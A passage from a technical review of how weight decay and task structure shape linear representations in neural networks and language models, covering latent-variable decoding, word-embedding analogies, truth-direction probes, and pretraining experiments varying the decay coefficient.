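Vafidis and colleagues tested the theorem on small transformers and on recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and update a hidden state. Each network received 20 noisy observations that a random network had scrambled. After training, the researchers froze each network and fitted a linear probe for x* on three quadrants of the latent plane. On the fourth quadrant, the probe's median R² was 0.96 for recurrent networks, compared with 0.97 when the fitting data covered all four. The noise limits R² to about 0.976, so 0.96 is close to the best possible score.

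The probes transferred poorly when there were fewer tasks than latent variables. With at least as many tasks as variables, they worked almost perfectly on transformers, while recurrent networks improved more gradually when there were many variables. Random features alone would not explain this dependence on the number of tasks.

The network also has to answer the questions at the same time for the latent variables to be decodable. In another experiment, a recurrent network learned two tasks but answered only the one indicated by a cue. It arranged its states along a separate line for each task, and the two latent variables were no longer decodable. When a network answers many questions at once, the latent variables can remain decodable even if some tasks depend on them nonlinearly. One such network still had an R² of 0.94 on the held-out quadrant when some of its training batches required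 it to decide whether the product of the two variables exceeded a threshold.

The listed training settings for these networks include no weight decay, so decoding and transfer to the fourth quadrant apparently did not require it. It is less clear whether the latent variables dominated the networks' activity. In one recurrent network with two latent variables, the first three principal components contained about 85% of the variance, so the latent variables could account for at most that much. No experiment tested whether weight decay would have raised their share.

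### Many tasks and a preference for simple functions

In the theorem above, the network's outputs determine the latent variables. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, ask instead which representation a network will learn when many would let it solve its tasks. They assume d latent variables equal to +1 or −1 and measure a function's complexity by its degree, the largest number of variables multiplied together in any of its terms. For example, position p has degree 1, and the exclusive-or p × c has degree 2. A network's total complexity is the degree of its representation plus the degrees of the functions that compute each task from that representation.

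For a single task, computing the answer directly from the input is never more complex than building a representation first. With many tasks, a shared representation pays off if the degrees it saves add up to more than d². But this doesn't determine which representation is best, as the example of the colored object shows:

| Task | Degree from (p, c) | Degree from (p, p × c) |
|---|---|---|
| Report p | 1 | 1 |
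| Report c | 1 | 2 |
| Report p × c | 2 | 1 |

If the three tasks are equally common, both representations have an average degree of 1.33. If p and c each make up 40% of the tasks and p × c makes up 20%, the first representation has an average degree of 1.2 and the second has 1.4, so the first is simpler.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if tasks are uniformly random, every representation that keeps all the information is equally complex on average. They also prove that if simple tasks are even slightly more common than they would be under uniform sampling, the least complex representation consists of the latent variables themselves, apart from their order and signs. The proof requires that some tasks have degree 1, although they conjecture that this condition is often unnecessary.

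Zhang and colleagues assume the preference for low degree rather than deriving it from training. They support the assumption with earlier findings that many networks tend to learn low-degree functions of binary inputs. They also prove that an architecture can undermine recovery if functions that are simple in the latent variables are complex for the network to compute.

Weight decay could contribute to this preference. As we saw, a penalty on one rank-two matrix does not favor (p, c) over (p, p × c), but later layers need a nonlinear computation to recover c from (p, p × c). If the network needs c often, a penalty on those layers might favor (p, c). This remains untested, because the theorem concerns degree, which is not the same as weight norm. The theorem also assumes that the representation has exactly as many binary coordinates as there are latent variables, which excludes the irrelevant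 variance found in wide layers.

### Parallel directions from word co-occurrence

Word2vec and GloVe learn word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words, from how often words appear near each other. In these embeddings, "king" − "man" + "woman" is often close to "queen", so the direction for gender is similar for royal and ordinary people.

Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this with a model in which every word is a combination of binary attributes, such as royal or not and female or male. Let M be how often two words appear together, divided by how often they would do so by chance. In the simplest case, each attribute multiplies M by 1 + s if the words share its value and by 1 − s if they don't. If one word has attributes a and b and the other has a′ and b′, all equal to +1 or −1, then

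M = (1 + s₁aa′)(1 + s₂bb′).

The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

log M = constant + γ₁aa′ + γ₂bb′, with γ = ½ ln[(1 + s)/(1 − s)].

GloVe and similar methods fit vectors whose inner products approximate log M. The inner products of the vectors (√γ₁a, √γ₂b) equal log M exactly, apart from the constant. These vectors form a rectangle, so each attribute corresponds to one direction and the parallelism score is 1.

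The result changes if the inner products have to match M itself. Multiplying out the product gives

M = 1 + s₁aa′ + s₂bb′ + s₁s₂(ab)(a′b′),

so the vectors become (1, √s₁a, √s₂b, √(s₁s₂)ab). This is the bent square again, with the exclusive-or as an extra coordinate. The parallelism score for the first attribute is (1 − s₂)/(1 + s₂), which is only 0.33 at s₂ = 0.5.

This difference also appeared in tests on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 19,544 analogies, where embeddings based on log M completed more analogies correctly than those based on M. Accuracy hardly fell when Korchinski and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences of the pairs that express a relation, such as "king" with "queen". According to the model, this is because the two words in each pair also differ in how often they appear with thousands of other words, and those counts remain.

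The embeddings in this study come directly from the leading eigenvectors of M or log M, so weight decay is irrelevant to the result. The number of dimensions still constrains them, because a low-dimensional embedding keeps only the strongest components. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies this to WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. Average co-occurrence falls as words get farther apart in WordNet, and extra dimensions add finer and finer distinctions.

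Gradient descent can restrict the components in a similar way if training stops early. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) solves the training of a close approximation to word2vec and shows that it learns orthogonal subspaces one at a time. The corpus statistics and the training settings together determine the final embeddings. The order of learning also depends on the loss. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a simplified model of next-token prediction in which all components develop at the same time under a weighted squared loss.

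### A direction for truth

A latent variable can help prediction even if no word names it. Linear probes can often distinguish true from false statements in language models, and *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this happens because false statements occur together. In a set of labeled news articles, 2.1% of the events with a definite label were false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as if falsehoods were independent. Recognizing one false statement therefore helps a model predict the next.

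The toy model learns sequences of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Knowing whether the attributes are correct or random lowers the loss on the last attribute by up to 0.69 at ρ = 0.5, but by at most 0.056 at ρ = 0.99.

A single attention layer followed by normalization, which divides the activations by their length, is enough to compute this variable. The attention layer averages two contributions:

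- Each subject contributes its usual attribute minus itself.
- Each attribute contributes its usual subject minus itself.

These cancel for a correct pair, but four terms remain for an incorrect one. If all coefficients are 1, the activations have a squared length of 2 for a correct pair and 3 for an incorrect one. Normalization then changes a coordinate that is always 1 to 0.71 for a correct pair and 0.58 for an incorrect one, so a linear probe can separate the two cases. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could do so without the normalization, because the activations would be a sum of one part for the subject and one for the attribute. A linear probe can't detect from such a sum whether the two match, just as it can't decode the exclusive-or from a flat square.

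In a simplified version, three gradient steps from zero weights produce the required weight structure without any penalty. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained all the weights of a one-layer transformer with 512 subjects at ρ = 0.99. It memorized the facts within 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly decodable only after about 7,500. Linear decodability took longer to appear at higher ρ and never appeared at ρ = 1. Small transformers trained on English sentences with paired true or false facts showed the same two phases.

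The delay resembles grokking, but whether weight decay controls it is untested. The fully trained one-layer networks all used Adam with the same weight decay setting, 0.00001. If this was decoupled weight decay, it would have shrunk each weight by only 0.005% over the whole run, but an L2 penalty could have had more effect.

### The truth direction in pretrained models

In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements to the model's activations made correct answers more likely again, so the model's output depends on the direction of that difference.

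Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the two phases in saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, a large language model trained on web text. Each prompt contained four factual statements, and the context before the last one was either entirely true or entirely false. The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random true context above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column shows how much more uncertain the model's prediction of the final word was after a false context.

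| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score | Extra uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see something like the two phases, because the extra uncertainty kept growing after memorization had slowed. The probe scores give little support for separate phases, since they rose almost together with memorization. By step 20,000, memorization had reached 75% of its final level, and the probe score had made 77% of its final gain over chance. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data.

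The experiments on Pythia also gave no evidence that normalization creates the truth direction. The variable became decodable gradually over many layers. The experiments therefore support the idea that a false context matters for prediction, but not the toy model's mechanism. All the checkpoints come from a single training run, so they can't show what effect a different λ would have had.

### How a penalty changes what the data require

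In the networks of Vafidis and colleagues, the tasks constrain only the part of the hidden layer that the readout uses, so they can guarantee that the latent variables are decodable. Whether those variables also dominate the representation may depend on weight decay, as in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues.

A penalty can also change the directions. Take the word model with two attributes of strength 0.5, and suppose that training minimizes ¼ of the squared error between the inner products and their targets, plus (λ′/2) times the sum of squared vector entries. As with products of two weight matrices, the penalty subtracts λ′ from each positive eigenvalue until it reaches zero. For M, the eigenvalues are 2 for each attribute and 1 for the exclusive-or, so the parallelism scores are:

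| λ′ | Vectors fitted to log M | Vectors fitted to M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the target is log M, the data alone make the directions parallel. When it is M, the weight decay penalty must remove the exclusive-or before the directions become parallel, and at λ′ = 1 it also halves the attributes' eigenvalues.

Whether this works depends on the data. If three attributes have strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the exclusive-or of the two strong ones has strength 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, far more than the weak attribute's 0.1. Any penalty strong enough to remove that exclusive-or would remove the weak attribute first.

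## What does weight decay do to linear probes of language models?

Stronger weight decay during pretraining tends to make sentiment and topic easier to decode from a language model with a linear probe. Han and colleagues found this in five groups of models by varying only the weight decay coefficient, λ, within each group. But a higher λ also changes a model's loss, the size of each training step relative to the weights, and how long old updates continue to affect the weights, any of which could explain the better probe results.

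### Weight decay when a model sees each text once

In most grokking experiments, a network trains on the same examples thousands of times, and weight decay penalizes memorizing them. A language model usually sees most of its training text only once, so it has less opportunity to memorize. Language models also have normalization layers, and if such a layer rescales the output of a weight matrix W to a fixed size, doubling W changes neither the network's output nor its loss. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) argues that for such matrices, the penalty on size cannot be the main reason weight decay helps.

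Shrinking W by the factor 1 − ηλ has no immediate effect on the output either. It matters because the next update is then larger relative to W and changes its direction more. Let R be the norm of W, and suppose that each update has norm U and is at right angles to W. As in a simple model from *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), each step then gives

R²_new = (1 − ηλ)²R² + η²U².

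The updates lengthen W and the decay shortens it until the two balance. For small ηλ, the balance is at

R = U√(η/(2λ)),

and each update then changes W by a fraction ηU/R = √(2ηλ). Raising λ tenfold therefore makes the weights about 3.2 times smaller and the relative steps about 3.2 times larger. Momentum changes the constants, but Wen and colleagues derive nearly the same dependence on η and λ for AdamW and Muon. Their derivation treats the gradients as pure noise, and real weight matrices satisfy the assumption about rescaling only approximately.

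Wen and colleagues tested this prediction directly by training one model with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2, and another with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The product ηλ is the same for both, so their relative steps should be too, but the second model's weights should be twice as large. As predicted, the query and key matrices they examined had about twice the norm in the second model, and the two training losses were almost identical.

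They also built Hyperball, an optimizer wrapper that removes weight decay from these matrices, keeps each matrix's norm fixed, and sets the relative step size directly. In 1.2-billion-parameter models, Muon with Hyperball used training tokens 20–30% more efficiently than AdamW, compared with about 10% for Muon with weight decay. A model can therefore get the lower loss that weight decay provides without being pushed toward small weights.

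In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) separated steps from norms in another way. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with λ = 0.15 for the first 44% of training and no decay afterward. When the decay ended, the model's cross-entropy loss was 0.26 nats higher than that of a model trained without decay. Its loss fell below the other model's after 73% of training and finished 0.028 nats lower. Early decay had left the weights smaller, so the steps stayed larger relative to the weights long after the decay ended.

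Arefin and colleagues then held all weight norms constant in a 162-million-parameter model and imposed the relative step sizes they had recorded in earlier runs. The step sizes from a run with early decay gave a final loss 0.022–0.023 nats lower than those from a run without decay. In the original runs, the difference was 0.017 nats. Step sizes alone were therefore enough to reproduce the gain, at least with Muon.

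### How long old updates last

Weight decay also determines how quickly a model's weights lose the traces of earlier training. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a way of writing AdamW that they credit to Wang and Aitchison:

θ_new = (1 − ηλ)θ + ηλx, with x = −(1/λ) m̂/(√v̂ + ε).

The weights are thus a moving average of the updates x, in which old updates fade over about 1/(ηλ) steps. A smaller λ gives early updates more influence on the final model, as *Straight to Zero* (2025) points out. This description is incomplete because each update depends on the current weights, but it predicts well which λ gives the lowest loss.

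Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of language models and expressed the best time scale as a fraction of the training run. This fraction fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tokens per parameter, from about 1 at one token per parameter to about 0.01 at 1,000. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common choice for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computing, it is about a fifth. The best λ also grows in proportion to the batch size, so the same λ can be strong in one training run and weak in another.

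### Pretraining with different λ

Han and colleagues trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models from scratch with AdamW, using 3 to 11 values of λ in each group, always including 0 and the usual 0.1. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 tasks, including mathematical and medical reasoning, commonsense questions and refusing harmful requests. The table gives the best λ tested, with fine-tuned performance averaged over six reasoning tasks. The last column follows from the published learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of data.

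| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning | 1/(ηλ) at λ = 0.1, relative to the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.7 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

In four of the five groups, the model with the lowest pretraining loss did not perform best after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues conclude that stronger weight decay makes models more plastic, meaning better able to learn from further training. The result held when they varied the learning rate in pretraining, and the learning rate, batch size and weight decay in fine-tuning.

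The last column shows that λ = 0.1 is weak in the shorter runs, because the time scale is longer than the run itself. For the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, we can work out from the learning-rate schedule how much of the early weights remains after about 14,300 steps:

| λ | 1/(ηλ) in steps | Initial weights remaining | Updates from the halfway point remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
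| 0.1 | 25,000 | 73% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 4,200 | 15% | 60% |
| 1 | 2,500 | 4% | 43% |

The rule from Bergsma and colleagues gives a best λ of about 0.8 for this group's pretraining loss, fairly close to the 0.6 that Han and colleagues found. For the longer runs it gives about 0.3, but 0.1 did better. Those runs used a different schedule, which keeps the learning rate at its peak for longer and so increases the effect of the same λ.

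### More accurate probes

Han and colleagues recorded each pretrained model's activations at the last token of each text. At each layer, they fitted one linear classifier to distinguish positive from negative movie reviews and another to sort news articles into four topics. Averaged over the two tasks, accuracy tended to be higher at every layer in models pretrained with a higher λ. The trend appeared in all five groups, although a slightly higher λ sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy a little. The paper plots the accuracies without listing them, so its main result here is the direction of the trend.

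Models with more accurate probes also tended to do better after fine-tuning. In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, a summary of the work, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) suggest that weight decay puts information into "a more accessible form", so that fine-tuning could adapt existing representations instead of learning new ones. They acknowledge in the original paper that this explanation rests on correlations, because it is hard to change a model's representations while keeping everything else the same.

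### Is it only a better model?

In the groups trained on 20 tokens per parameter, moderate increases in λ above 0.1 lowered the pretraining loss. The probes in these groups could be more accurate simply because the models are better, since a model that predicts text better may also represent sentiment and topic better, whatever caused the improvement.

The OLMo-2 models trained on 140 tokens per parameter are better evidence. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 or 1 increased their pretraining loss. Their average accuracy on five standard benchmarks, measured before fine-tuning, fell from 61% at λ = 0.1 to 60% at 0.3 and 56% at 1. The probes still tended to be more accurate at higher λ, so a lower loss cannot be the whole explanation. However, this group had only four models, and the one with λ = 0.1 came from an earlier project.

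Larger relative steps and faster fading are harder to rule out, because both change whenever λ changes at a fixed learning rate. To check their fine-tuning results, Han and colleagues pretrained nine OLMo-2 models with three learning rates and three values of λ. Two of these models could help separate those effects from the effect of small weights. One used η = 0.0002 and λ = 1, and the other used η = 0.0004 and λ = 0.6. Their products ηλ are 0.0002 and 0.00024, so their relative steps and time scales should be similar once the norms settle, but the second model's weights should be about 1.8 times as large. If probes were equally accurate on both, steps or fading would be the likelier cause. If they were clearly more accurate on the first, small weights would probably matter in themselves. Han and colleagues report how the models performed after fine-tuning, but not how well probes worked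 on them.

Even if fading is the cause, it could help a probe either by making the model represent sentiment more clearly or by removing leftovers from the model's random initial weights. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, weight decay mainly removed irrelevant variance. A probe fitted to a limited number of reviews can overfit to such variance, so removing it would raise accuracy on new reviews even if the model represented sentiment no more clearly. If this is why a high λ helps, its advantage should shrink as researchers fit the probe to more examples.

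The paper also doesn't report probes on untrained copies of the models. A probe might decode topic even from these, because topic is often easy to guess from single words and the attention layers of a random transformer already mix earlier words into the activations at the last token. The missing comparison matters less for the trend with λ, since all the models in a group start from the same kind of random weights.

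Activation size is a smaller concern. If stronger weight decay shrinks the activations and the probes were trained with a fixed penalty, the real effect of λ would be larger than the measured one.

The experiment also tests only whether sentiment is decodable, not whether it has the same direction in other text, such as product reviews, or how much of the variance it accounts for. The toy model of Liu and colleagues suggests that the trend could even reverse for rare variables.

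### Attention ranks and memory of the training text

Han and colleagues also tested whether weight decay lowers the rank of attention matrices at this scale, as the theory of matrix products predicts. They measured the share of singular values, starting from the largest, needed to reach 95% of the total. Each attention head in the OLMo-2 models has 128 dimensions, so the product of its query and key matrices has at most 128 nonzero singular values. If all 128 were equal, 122 of them would be needed to reach 95%.

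At the usual λ = 0.1, the products were close to full rank. At λ = 1, the rank measure for the query–key product was about half as large, but the value–projection product was still close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the value–projection product hardly changed up to λ = 1. Above that, both the rank and the models' performance collapsed. More training did not lower the ranks by itself.

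Kobayashi and colleagues concluded from smaller models that too much rank reduction hurts language modeling. In the OLMo-2 models, lower rank was associated with better pretraining and fine-tuning results up to λ = 0.6. Han and colleagues suggest that a lower query–key rank keeps a model from fitting noise in its training data.

But this drop in rank probably does not directly explain the better probes. Weight decay mostly lowered the rank of the query–key product, which determines where a head attends. The head's output passes through the value–projection product instead, so a low query–key rank does not restrict the activations to fewer dimensions. It could still improve them if it led heads to attend to more useful tokens.

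Han and colleagues also compared the loss on new text with the loss on training text after training. In the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, this gap shrank steadily as λ increased. So models memorize some of their training text even in a single pass, and they memorize less with stronger decay. This fits the moving-average picture, but it does not show that memorizing less makes probes more accurate, because increasing λ could cause both separately.

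Han and colleagues call it an open question whether the benefits extend to much larger models. The benefits may also depend on the optimizer. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) describes frontier training as shifting from AdamW to Muon. Muon spreads learning over more directions, so weight decay may have a different effect on the representations learned with it.

### Sharing knowledge between copies of a language

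Bergsma, Arefin and their colleagues also varied λ in pretraining, but they studied the loss and the training process and did not fit probes. Han and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jae-Hun Lee and others in which weight decay made the representations of self-supervised image models transfer better to new tasks. Standard evaluations of these models did not show this benefit, so the best λ was hard to choose.

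Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, came closer to testing whether directions stay the same. They gave small language models several copies of English, each with its own set of tokens. The word "apple" is therefore an unrelated symbol in each copy, although the copies have identical statistics. An efficient model would learn English once and use it for all copies.

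The models mostly learned each copy separately. The final loss was 3.93 nats for the single-copy model, which had 14.7 million parameters, and it was 0.15 nats higher with two copies and 0.31 higher with four. A shared solution exists, because models that started with the same word vectors in both copies did as well as a single-copy model, but models trained from ordinary random weights did not reach it.

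Howe and Wingate then added translation pairs, in which the same text appears in one copy and then in another. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but for most numbers of copies they still did not share what they had learned about English across copies. Without weight decay, the pairs helped only with eight copies. Howe and Wingate have no explanation for why more copies make sharing easier.

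Weight decay lowered this threshold from eight copies to six when 75% of the training data consisted of translation pairs. With six copies, the loss fell sharply to about 4.07 nats as λ rose from 0.05 to 0.2. With five copies, it stayed near 4.34 at every λ. In models trained without translation pairs, changing λ changed the loss by less than 0.03 nats. So weight decay helped the models use evidence that the copies were related, but it did not make them find the relation without translation pairs.

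Weight decay accumulated over a million training steps at a learning rate of 0.00002. The total decay, ηλ times the number of steps, was 1 at λ = 0.05, 2 at λ = 0.1 and 4 at λ = 0.2. The networks of Pracher and colleagues began to grok at a similar total decay. A longer run at λ = 0.05 might therefore also lead to sharing with six copies, in which case weight decay would affect only how soon sharing happens. Howe and Wingate trained one model for each setting, so the exact threshold could also depend on the random initial weights.

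A lower loss suggests shared knowledge but does not show how the model represents it, so Howe and Wingate ran the same text through a model in different copies and measured the cosine similarity between middle-layer activations. With six copies, the similarity showed no clear trend as λ increased, even though the loss fell.

But this measure can miss shared directions. In the experiments with translation pairs, the models added a learned vector to every token to mark its copy. Suppose a text's activations are x + u₁ in one copy and x + u₂ in another, where x has length 1, the copy vectors u₁ and u₂ have length 2, and all three are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between the two activations is only 0.2. But a change in the text's meaning shifts x by the same amount in both copies, so the parallelism score for every variable is 1. Subtracting each copy's mean activation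 before comparing the texts' activations would fix this. A more direct test would be to fit a topic probe on one copy and evaluate it on the others, for each value of λ.
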